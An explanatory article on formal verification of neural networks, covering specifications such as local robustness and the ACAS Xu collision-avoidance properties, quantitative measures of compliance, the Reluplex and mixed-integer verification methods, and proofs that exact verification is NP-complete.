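# Formal verification of neural networks: checking a specification, measuring compliance, and the cost of scale

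## What is being proved when a neural network is verified?

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a stated set. It takes its aims and many of its tools from formal methods, the field of computer science concerned with proving ordinary programs and circuits correct. The demand comes mostly from engineering in which one wrong output can kill people, such as in aviation, driving and medicine. Training gives no such assurance, because it tunes a network on a finite set of examples and doesn't establish how the network behaves on other inputs.

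### The network as a formula

A proof is possible in principle because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function. It takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or readings from an aircraft's sensors, passes them through layers of small computing units called neurons, and outputs other numbers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Most verification research deals with one activation function, the rectified linear unit, or ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

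Without ReLUs, all the layers would merge into a single weighted sum, and you could find its largest value over a range of inputs by looking at the signs of the weights. The ReLUs put kinks in the function. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an early verifier of the same name, traces the difficulty of proving anything about networks to these activation functions.

A very small network is enough to show the problem. The example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons whose values it adds together:

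y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.5, the first neuron receives 1 and the second receives 0, so y = 1. At x1 = −0.5 and x2 = 0.2, the two sums are −0.3 and −0.7, so both ReLUs return 0 and y = 0. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both neurons receive 1, so y = 2.

### The specification

A verifier needs a specification, which states precisely which outputs are allowed for which inputs. The specification nearly always requires that every input in a given set produce an output in a second given set. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) writes this as x ∈ D_in implies f(x) ∈ D_out, where f is the network. The input set D_in is usually a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each input.

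Two specifications for the example network share the same input set, the square in which x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1. Specification A requires y to be at most 2.5 everywhere in the square, and specification B requires it to be at most 1.5. The network satisfies A but not B.

The point x1 = 1, x2 = 0 disproves B, because y = 2 there. Such a point is called a counterexample, meaning an input in the set on which the network breaks the specification. Anyone can check it by running the network once. Proving A takes more work. A holds at all three points above, but a proof has to cover the infinitely many other points in the square too.

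The best-known specification is local robustness, which requires a classifier to give the same answer for every input within a given distance of a chosen input. Interest in it comes from the discovery that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier return the wrong label. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that detects traffic signs for a self-driving car. The specification fixes one photograph and a number ε, and allows each pixel to change by at most ε, so the input set is a box centred on the photograph. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest, so the output set contains every list of scores in which the original class still has the highest score.

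A local proof for one photograph implies nothing about the next one, and a box of small pixel changes does not normally include a rotated or rescaled version of the same sign. Definitions also differ on whether the label must be correct. Katz and colleagues require only that the label stays the same, so a network that gives the photograph and everything near it the same wrong label counts as robust. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) requires the correct label throughout.

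### The ACAS Xu networks

The other standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues horizontal turn advisories. Its designers worked out the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a lookup table. Even after heavy thinning, the table is more than 2 gigabytes, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory of a current flight management computer at 512 megabytes. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

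There are 45 of these networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left and weak right turns (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right turns (3 degrees per second). The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

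Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications, called properties, for these networks. Property 3, for example, applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and on a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (almost directly opposite), with the network's own aircraft flying at least 980 feet per second and the intruder at least 960. For every input within these bounds, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The table summarizes all ten properties, with Reluplex's 2017 results.

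| Property | Situation | Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | Holds on 41, timeout on 4 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Violated on 35, holds on 1 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | "Clear of conflict" does not win | 42 | Holds |
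| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower | "Clear of conflict" does not win | 42 | Holds |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" wins | 1 | Holds |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" wins | 1 | Holds |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn wins | 1 | Timeout |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" wins | 1 | Violated |
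| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory "weak right" | "Strong left" wins | 1 | Holds |
| 10 | Intruder far away, previous advisory "strong left" | "Clear of conflict" wins | 1 | Holds |

Later work checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, as part of a set of 186 pairs of network and property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 in that year's competition. The specification holds for 139 pairs and fails for 47.

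A violation does not always mean that the network is at fault. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a mismatch between the network and the lookup table, which the developers planned to remove by retraining. The 35 violations of property 2 arose because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. A network that has just advised a turn may therefore rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The developers decided that this was acceptable, which in effect means that the specification was too strict.

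A specification can also be too weak. All ten properties concern a single run of a network, whereas avoiding a collision takes a long series of runs, one per second, with both aircraft moving in between. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the full loop of advisories and aircraft motion under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their search usually took less than a minute to find a starting position that led to a near mid-air collision (a horizontal distance under 500 feet at the same altitude). In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system commanded a turn that took it back in. The proofs of the individual properties remain correct, but together they do not prove that the aircraft stay apart.

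### Why testing and attacks are not enough

Engineers usually check software by running it many times. Before Reluplex, they had evaluated the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that this cannot rule out faulty behaviour between the simulated cases. Bak and Tran measured how much such testing can miss by running batches of 1.5 million random encounters under their own idealised conditions, with a hundred batches for each of two settings. The average batch had about 17 collisions when both aircraft flew at the same altitude and 0.07 when they started at different altitudes. The second average amounts to seven collisions in 150 million encounters, so at least 93 of those hundred batches found none, even though the system does produce collisions.

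Testing amounts to proof when the input set is finite and small enough to test completely. Christensen and colleagues rely on this for simplified, open-source relatives of the ACAS Xu networks. They run the network on every point of the lookup table's grid and store the correct advisory for each point it gets wrong. The resulting guarantee covers the grid points but not the continuous space between them. Images have too many possible inputs to test this way, even on a grid. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, there are up to 3^3072 pictures to test, a number with 1,466 digits.

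An adversarial attack searches for counterexamples in a more targeted way than random testing. The standard method, projected gradient descent, computes the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the network's error, takes a step in that direction, moves back into the permitted set if the step has left it, and repeats. A successful attack produces a counterexample, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) stresses that a failed attack leaves the question open, because there may be no counterexample or the search may have missed it.

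Zhou and colleagues built networks with counterexamples that attacks fail to find. They trained each network to give wrong answers at chosen points but correct answers at any nearby points an attack found. They then discarded the cases that a stronger attack could still break, which left 206 planted counterexamples across 26 networks. The usual attacks missed all of these, so their failure was not evidence that the networks were robust.

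### What a verifier can answer

A verifier also looks for a counterexample, but it accounts for the entire input set. Reluplex, for instance, checks whether any permitted input violates the specification. If it can show that no such input exists, the specification holds. A verifier can therefore return "holds" with a proof, "violated" with a counterexample, or "unknown".

How useful a verifier's answers are depends on its soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false result, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. It is hard to achieve both properties together, but easy to achieve either one alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers "holds" is complete.

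Definitions of soundness vary slightly. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) applies the term to both proofs and counterexamples, while *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) applies it only to the claim that a property is true. The narrower definition covers the more dangerous error, a false "holds", because it looks exactly like a true one. Anyone can catch a false "violated" by running the network on the supposed counterexample.

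An incomplete verifier is sound but may answer "unknown" however long it runs. Suppose a method can prove an upper limit on the example network's output, but not necessarily the lowest one. If that limit is 2.5 or less, specification A holds. If it is higher, the result is "unknown", because the true maximum could still be 2.5 or less. A complete verifier would keep splitting the problem into smaller pieces until it had an answer. But completeness guarantees an answer only if time is unlimited, and Reluplex, a complete verifier, ran out of time on property 7.

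Qualitative verification checks whether a network satisfies the specification for every input in the set. Quantitative verification measures how fully the network satisfies it, for example by calculating the share of the square on which the example network satisfies specification B.

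## How does measuring compliance differ from checking it?

The example network is small enough to calculate by hand how much of the square violates specification B, which limits y to 1.5. The two ReLUs switch on and off along the square's diagonals, which divide it into four quarters. In the right-hand quarter, both neurons are active and y = 2·x1, which exceeds 1.5 where x1 is above 0.75. In the top and bottom quarters, only one neuron is active and y = x1 + |x2|, which exceeds 1.5 in a small triangle at the right-hand corner of each. In the left-hand quarter, y is 0. The violating regions have areas of 0.4375, 0.0625 and 0.0625, a total of 0.5625 out of the square's area of 4. The network therefore violates B on 9/64 of the square, a violation share of 14.06%, and complies on the other 55/64 (85.94%).

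### A specification with a proportion in it

Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, build this kind of measurement into the specification. Their definition uses the preimage, the set of inputs that the network maps into a given set of outputs. If I is the input set and O the set of allowed outputs, the preimage within I is

f_I⁻¹(O) = {x ∈ I : f(x) ∈ O}

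The network satisfies the quantitative property (I, O, p), for a proportion p between 0 and 1, if

vol(f_I⁻¹(O)) / vol(I) ≥ p

In two dimensions, volume means area. The preimage for specification B fills 55/64 of the square, so the example network satisfies the property for p = 0.85 but not for p = 0.9.

Zhang and colleagues proved two such properties for trained networks. One network assigns each position on a two-by-two grid to one of four parking lots. They required it to pick the first lot on at least 95% of that lot's area, and proved that it does so on at least 95.2%. The other network is part of a system that tells aircraft when to climb or descend. They required it to give the correct advisory, "clear of conflict", on at least 90% of a chosen set of encounters, and proved that it does so on at least 90.8%.

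With p = 1, the property is almost the same as the ordinary yes-or-no question. A specification that holds everywhere holds on 100% of the volume, but one that holds on 100% of the volume can still fail at some points, because points and lines have no area. Suppose the specification required y to be strictly below 2. The example network would break it only along the edge x1 = 1, so p = 1 would hold even though the specification was false. This cannot happen with a limit such as "at most 1.5". The output of a ReLU network changes continuously, so any point above the limit has neighbours above it that together fill some area. For a box of inputs and limits of this kind, p = 1 is therefore equivalent to the specification holding everywhere.

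Soundness and completeness carry over to any p. A sound verifier returns "true" only if the preimage fills at least the proportion p. A complete one never returns "unknown", and returns "false" only if the preimage fills less than p. Suppose a verifier has proved that the example network obeys B on at least 80% of the square. It can return "true" for p = 0.8, but to return "true" for p = 0.85 it has to find more compliant area. To return "false" for p = 0.9, it has to prove that violations fill more than 10% of the square. Below p = 1, a "false" therefore requires a proof about whole regions, as a "true" does, because any finite number of counterexamples has zero area.

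A percentage from a verifier can measure how much of the set of compliant inputs it has identified, rather than what share of all inputs comply. For one specification of a controller that balances a pole on a cart, the leading verifier α,β-CROWN returned "no". Zhang and colleagues found a region of guaranteed-correct inputs that covers an estimated 94.9% of the preimage, the set of all inputs that meet the specification. If the preimage were half of the input set, that region would be about 47% of the inputs.

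### Other quantities

Researchers also use "quantitative" for several measures that do not involve volume.

The violation share treats all inputs as equally likely. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a stated probability distribution, such as that of a random disturbance, and computes a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. The choice of distribution can decide the result. In the example network, every violation of B has x1 above 0.5, and every input with x1 above 0.75 is a violation. The probability of a violation is therefore zero if x1 is spread evenly between −1 and 0.5. It is 28.1% if x1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with x2 still covering its full range, and 100% if a faulty sensor keeps x1 above 0.75.

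A certified radius is a distance around one input within which the specification provably holds. Distance is usually measured by the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the inputs within distance r of the origin form a box with sides of length 2r. The largest output in that box is 2r, so B holds up to a radius of exactly 0.75. Around (0.5, 0), the radius is only 0.25. An incomplete verifier may certify less than the true radius, but never more.

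The worst excess measures how badly the network breaks a specification. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) writes a specification as F(x, y) ≤ 0, where x is the input and y the output. For specification B, F = y − 1.5, and the worst excess, which is the maximum of F over the square, is 0.5. For specification A, which allows outputs up to 2.5, the maximum is −0.5, so the network complies with a margin of 0.5. The excess is useful when the output has a physical unit, such as metres or degrees. It is harder to interpret for a classifier, because multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies the excess by ten without changing any label.

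Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. Each proof covers the worst case around one test input, so an input counts as a failure even if the network misclassifies only a billionth of the region around it. The percentage, however, is an average over the test set.

Qin and colleagues use the same kind of count for other specifications, and show how to bracket the true figure when exact verification is too expensive:

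verified share ≤ true share ≤ share surviving attack

The verified share is too low if the verifier misses some proofs, and the share surviving attack is too high if the attack misses some counterexamples. The true share lies between the two, so neither can be wrong by more than the gap between them. One of the tested networks predicts the motion of a damped pendulum, which must never gain energy. This network has only three inputs, so it could also be checked by brute force on a grid of more than 239,000 points. With input changes of up to 0.02, brute force confirmed the energy rule for 73.98% of test points, and the much faster verifier proved it for 70.00%. With changes of up to 0.06, the difference grew to 22.05 percentage points. A low verified share can therefore result from a weak verifier as well as a bad network.

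These measures can rank two networks in opposite orders. Consider a second network on the same square:

y = 100·ReLU(x1 − 0.10) − 200·ReLU(x1 − 0.12) + 100·ReLU(x1 − 0.14)

Its output is zero except on a narrow ridge, where it peaks at 2 at x1 = 0.12. The table compares the two networks on specification B. The last row counts how many of the four test points (−0.5, 0), (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0) have B holding everywhere within a distance of 0.3.

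| Measure | Example network | Ridge network |
|---|---|---|
| Violation share | 14.06% | 0.5% |
| Probability of a violation, x1 evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 28.1% | 1% |
| Radius around the origin | 0.75 | 0.115 |
| Worst excess | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Test points that hold within 0.3 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The ridge network is about 28 times better when measured by violation share, but more than six times worse when measured by radius around the origin. It is the better choice for inputs picked at random, and the worse one against an opponent who makes small changes to the origin.

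### Converting checks into measures and back

Any measure becomes a check when it is compared with a threshold. The quantitative property (I, O, p) is such a check, because a verifier returns "true" or "false" for it. *BaB-prob* (2025) also uses a threshold. It adds Gaussian noise to a correctly classified input and tests whether the network keeps the required margin with a probability of at least 0.95.

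The threshold for the worst excess is zero, and many ordinary verifiers compute such a number internally but report only its sign. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes robustness verification as finding the correct class's smallest lead over any other class, across all permitted changes to the input. If that lead is positive, the network is robust. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe verifiers that compute an easier-to-compute version of this number over a set that contains all the true outputs and possibly others. A positive result is still a proof, but a negative one may come from an output the network never produces, so the verifier splits the problem into parts and computes the number again for each.

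Repeated checks can also locate the largest radius at which a specification holds. If a specification holds in a box, it also holds in every smaller box with the same centre, so each check can halve the range of possible radii. For the example network and a range from 0 to 1, B holds at 0.5 and 0.75 and fails at 0.875, 0.8125 and 0.78125, so five checks place the radius between 0.75 and 0.78125. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses a similar search to choose how much each of its test images may change. The same method can narrow down the worst excess if the output limit is varied instead of the radius.

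Measuring the violation share requires checking separate pieces of the input set. If you cut the square into 64 equal cells, B holds throughout 54 of them, fails everywhere except on the edges in 8, and holds in only part of the other 2. The violation share is therefore between 8/64 and 10/64.

Converting one measure directly into another usually loses a lot of information. The radius of 0.75 guarantees that B holds on a box covering 56.25% of the square, which limits the violation share to at most 43.75%, three times the true figure. The loss gets much worse with more inputs. For a picture made of 3,072 numbers, a box with three quarters of the full width in every direction has only about 10⁻³⁸⁴ of the full volume, so even a good radius provides almost no information about the violation share.

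### From correct programs to degrees of correctness

The idea of measuring compliance predates neural network verification. In *From boolean to quantitative notions of correctness*, Henzinger (2010) criticised the division of systems into correct and incorrect ones. In his example, two systems may both break the rule that every request must be granted, but one may grant a much larger fraction of requests than the other. He proposed replacing the verdict with a distance between the system and the property. This distance is either the worst or the average of the values assigned to the system's possible behaviours.

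A yes-or-no verdict is a special case of measuring the distance between a system and its requirement. In *Quantitative reactive modeling and verification*, Henzinger (2013) defines the classical distance as 0 if the system satisfies the requirement and 1 if it does not, and he suggests allowing other real numbers. *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* (2022) illustrates the benefit with two models that both fail a specification, one at a distance of 2 from it and the other at a distance of 59. An ordinary model checker gives the same answer for both.

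*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) brought the distinction to neural networks as the difference between finding one violating input and counting them all. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) gives a small example, a formula that is true when two statements are both true or both false. Checking establishes only that the formula can be true, while counting finds that there are 2 ways to make it true.

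Baluta and colleagues could count violating inputs because they worked with binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1 and whose inputs are strings of bits. With n bits there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, so the count divided by 2ⁿ is the probability of a violation if all inputs are equally likely. An exact count is usually infeasible, so their method estimates it to within a chosen factor with a chosen confidence.

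### Is the worst case the right standard?

A verdict of "violated" is not enough to rank networks. Katz and colleagues found 35 ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2, but the verdicts do not show which of them is worst. Downing and Bultan (2023), in *The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis*, make the same argument about self-driving cars. Heavy rain will always cause some errors in recognising lanes, so every candidate network fails if the specification allows no errors, and the engineer needs to know which one fails least. They add that a radius, the distance to the nearest error, is not enough to rank networks either, since two networks can have the same radius but very different numbers of errors beyond it.

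A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show whether retraining has helped. Baluta and colleagues tested two training methods meant to harden networks against attack, and the networks trained this way were less robust than the plain one. A yes-or-no check would not have revealed this wherever both versions had at least one violating input.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that worst-case robustness is the wrong requirement for practical networks, because it is too strong for them to meet and because real inputs come from distributions that were not chosen to cause errors. They propose requiring robustness with a probability of at least 1 − ε, for a small ε. Webb (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, likewise prefers estimating the probability of violation to reporting only that a network is not verifiable.

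Measuring compliance relies on an assumption about where inputs come from, which is its weak point because an adversary does not draw inputs at random. The difference is large when a network takes many input numbers. Suppose an image classifier changes its label when the sum of its 3,072 input numbers rises by 320ε, and each number may move by at most ε. An adversary can cause this by raising every number by about a tenth of ε. Random changes, spread evenly between −ε and ε, mostly cancel out, and their sum has a standard deviation of 32ε. A rise of 320ε is therefore ten standard deviations away and has a probability below 10⁻²², so the violation share is practically zero even though an adversary can easily cause a violation.

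Even without an adversary, someone has to justify the distribution. Henzinger (2013) wanted numbers instead of verdicts but still put the worst case first, because probabilities are much harder to justify for a single program's inputs than for the load on a computer network. His position also shows that a measurement can describe the worst case rather than an average, as a radius and a worst excess both do.

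Worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain for large systems and depend on assumptions about the environment, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). Some workshop participants worried that exaggerated worst cases could make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe. According to the report, probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems, but they can miss rare events and break down when the inputs change.

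The disagreement is therefore largely about who or what chooses the input. If an attacker chooses it, the sensible guarantee is a qualitative, yes-or-no one that covers every change the attacker can make, or a certified radius large enough to include all those changes. Downing and Bultan also accept a yes-or-no check for outcomes that must never occur. If the input varies because of sensor noise whose distribution engineers have measured, the probability of compliance under that distribution is more informative, as long as they keep checking that the noise still follows it. To choose between two versions of a network, engineers can compare the share of inputs that violate the specification, or the certified accuracy, provided they use the same inputs and the same verifier for both versions.

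Fairness specifications are often stated as a share of cases. Baluta and colleagues count how often a network that recommends salaries changes its recommendation when only the applicant's recorded gender changes. A single such change would disprove perfect equality, but it would not show whether the network treats women worse in general. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes quantitative reasoning as more expressive than any qualitative approach for such properties.

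The acceptable violation probability also depends on how often the network runs. If a controller runs once per second and has a one-in-a-million chance of a violation on each run, it would produce a violation every 11.6 days of continuous operation, on average.

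## Why is an exact yes or no so expensive?

An exact verifier checks a ReLU network case by case, where each case is a pattern of on and off neurons. Each neuron is either on and passes its input through unchanged, or off and outputs zero. Within one pattern, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and the inputs that produce the pattern are those that satisfy one linear inequality per neuron. Finding the largest output within a pattern is therefore a linear program, the task of maximising a weighted sum under linear inequalities, which computers solve quickly even with thousands of variables.

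In the example network, the neurons receive x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Both values range from −2 to 2 over the square, so each neuron can be on or off. This gives four patterns, one for each quarter of the square.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Inputs with this pattern | Output y | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | −x1 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 | 2·x1 | 2, for example at (1, 0) |
| On | Off | x2 ≥ x1 and x2 ≥ −x1 | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
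| Off | On | x2 ≤ x1 and x2 ≤ −x1 | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| Off | Off | x1 ≤ x2 ≤ −x1 | 0 | 0 |

The four patterns cover the square, so y never exceeds 2. This proves specification A, which allows outputs up to 2.5.

An exact answer takes so much computation because there are so many patterns to check. A neuron is unstable if its input can be either positive or negative within the input set, and k unstable neurons allow up to 2^k patterns. For the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these patterns can't occur, because the network has only five inputs. A layer of 50 neurons can cut a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 pieces, and six such layers into at most about 1.8 × 10³⁸. A computer that solved a billion linear programs per second would still need more than 10²¹ years to go through that many, so a practical exact method has to rule out large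 groups of patterns at once.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex gives every variable a value so that all the equations hold, although some values may lie outside their permitted ranges. It brings these back into range one at a time, changing other variables to keep the equations true. If no permitted change can bring a variable into range, the problem has no solution.

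Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function. It then has to repair each mismatch. Here is how it could find a violation of specification B, which limits y to 1.5, by searching for an input with y of at least 1.6. All variables start at 0.

1. Reluplex raises y to 1.6. Since y is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, it also raises the first neuron's output to 1.6.
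2. The first neuron's input is still 0, so Reluplex sets it to 1.6 as well, which pushes x1 up to 1.6.
3. x1 may not exceed 1. Reluplex lowers it to 1 and raises x2 to 0.6, which keeps their sum at 1.6.
4. The second neuron's input is now 0.4, but its output is still 0. Raising the output to 0.4 while y stays at 1.6 pulls the first neuron's output down to 1.2.
5. Reluplex resets the first neuron's output to 1.6 and lets y rise to 2.

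Everything now agrees, and (1, 0.6) is a counterexample. The search never had to consider the on and off cases separately.

Repairs can also keep repeating, especially if no counterexample exists. Once Reluplex has repaired the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into one case with the neuron off and one with it on. For specification A, it would search for an output of at least 2.5. If the first neuron is off, y equals the second neuron's output, which is at most 2, so Reluplex can close this case without splitting the second neuron. If the first neuron is on, splitting the second gives y = x1 + x2 or y = 2·x1, and neither can exceed 2. That makes three cases instead of four. The reduction grows with the size of the network, because closing a case early removes every on/off pattern within it.

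Reluplex also recalculates the limits on the other variables after a split, which can fix further neurons as on or off. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed all the rest. If the limits contradict each other, Reluplex looks for the split that caused the contradiction. If it was the fifth of eight nested splits, for example, Reluplex can undo the last three without exploring their alternatives.

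Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, all of which had a solution. With four hours per query, two solvers solved none, two solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 93 seconds on the slowest. Checking the full properties took much longer, as the following averages show.

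| Property | Result | Networks | Time per network | Splits per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds | 41 | 2.7 hours | 37,131 |
| 2 | Violated | 35 | 39 minutes | 8,129 |
| 3 | Holds | 42 | 11 minutes | 1,240 |
| 4 | Holds | 42 | 5 minutes | 570 |
| 5 | Holds | 1 | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| 6 | Holds | 1 | 50 hours | 548,496 |
| 8 | Violated | 1 | 11 hours | 116,697 |
| 9 | Holds | 1 | 28 hours | 227,002 |
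| 10 | Holds | 1 | 5.5 hours | 88,520 |

These times are out of date. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe allowed 116 seconds per property, and three tools settled every case within that limit, including property 7, which is missing from the table because Reluplex timed out. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on graphics processors. The half a million splits in 2017 were already a tiny fraction of the possible patterns.

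### One binary variable per unstable neuron

The other classic exact method hands the case analysis to a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, first compute a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each neuron's input z. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and its output h equals z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and h = 0. Only an unstable neuron needs a binary variable a, along with four inequalities:

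h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·a

h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

with a equal to 0 or 1.

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The inequalities therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. In the example network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the first neuron has h1 ≤ 2·a1 and h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2·(1 − a1). The second has the same constraints, with h2, a2 and x1 − x2 in place of h1, a1 and x1 + x2. The solver maximises h1 + h2 and returns 2.

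The solver uses a technique called branch and bound. It computes limits on the output for whole groups of combinations of the binary variables and discards the groups that cannot affect the answer, so it does not try every combination.

Much of the speed depends on finding tight limits l and u beforehand. Tjeng and colleagues start with a cheap calculation from the ranges of the previous layer, and solve linear programs for tighter limits only if a neuron still looks unstable. They also compute the limits only for the small box around the image being checked. Computing them for all possible images instead raised the average time for one classifier of handwritten digits from 3.5 to 58 seconds per image. Their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that turns an image into a chosen wrong class, although they took Reluplex's times from an earlier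 study instead of rerunning it.

### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

Katz and colleagues showed that verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which anyone can check a "yes" quickly, given the right evidence. Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, and the evidence is the counterexample. A question is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other question in NP can be translated into it efficiently, so a fast method for one NP-complete question would give a fast method for all of NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If they are right, better engineering cannot make exact verification fast in every case. A "no" means that the specification holds, and nobody knows of a form of evidence for it that is always short. Counting the violating inputs is harder still.

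The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a verification problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of three-part clauses, such as "x1 or x2 or x3" and "not x1 or x2 or not x3". A clause is true if at least one of its parts is true. The puzzle is to find out whether some way of setting the variables to true or false makes every clause true.

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU is enough to evaluate the clause "x1 or x2 or x3":

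c = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3)

If all three inputs are 0, the ReLU returns 1 and c = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and c = 1. For a negated variable, the encoding replaces x with 1 − x, so "not x1 or x2 or not x3" becomes 1 − ReLU(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1). The network adds up the values of all m clauses, and the total is m exactly when every clause is true.

This works as long as every input is 0 or 1, but an input box also contains the fractions in between. If every input is 0.5, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true even in a formula that nobody can satisfy. The network therefore needs a second component for each input:

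b = ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5

For x between 0 and 1, b is 0 at the two ends and negative in between, such as −0.5 at x = 0.5. The verification problem is then to find an input for which the clauses total m and every b is 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

The component b corrects the original proof. Katz and colleagues had used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They believed this would force x close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange pointed out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) that every x between 0 and 1 passes this test. For example, both ReLUs return 0 at x = 0.5.

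Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that the problem belongs to NP. A counterexample is quick to check only if its numbers aren't too long to write down, and the original proof gave no limit on their length. Sälzer and Lange instead used the ReLUs' on/off pattern as the evidence. Given the right pattern, a linear program finds a counterexample, and a standard theorem limits the number of digits the counterexample needs. The original conclusion stands, and they strengthened it by showing that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It can be solved in polynomial time (a fixed power of the problem's size) if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

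The verification competition uses the same translation to look for bugs in verifiers. Its SAT ReLU benchmark contains 100 networks built from random formulas with 2 to 100 variables, and half of the formulas have a solution. The right answer for each network is known in advance, so a wrong answer from a verifier reveals a bug.

### Approximation, few inputs and random noise

According to *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification*, an online guide, Weng and colleagues proved in 2018 that even approximating the true radius around an input within any constant factor is NP-hard. Unless all NP problems have fast solutions, no fast method can therefore guarantee for every network that the radius it certifies is at least a fixed share of the true one, such as a tenth.

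Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating a network's largest output within any factor is NP-hard. Such an approximation would have to distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one, however small, which is already a hard verification problem.

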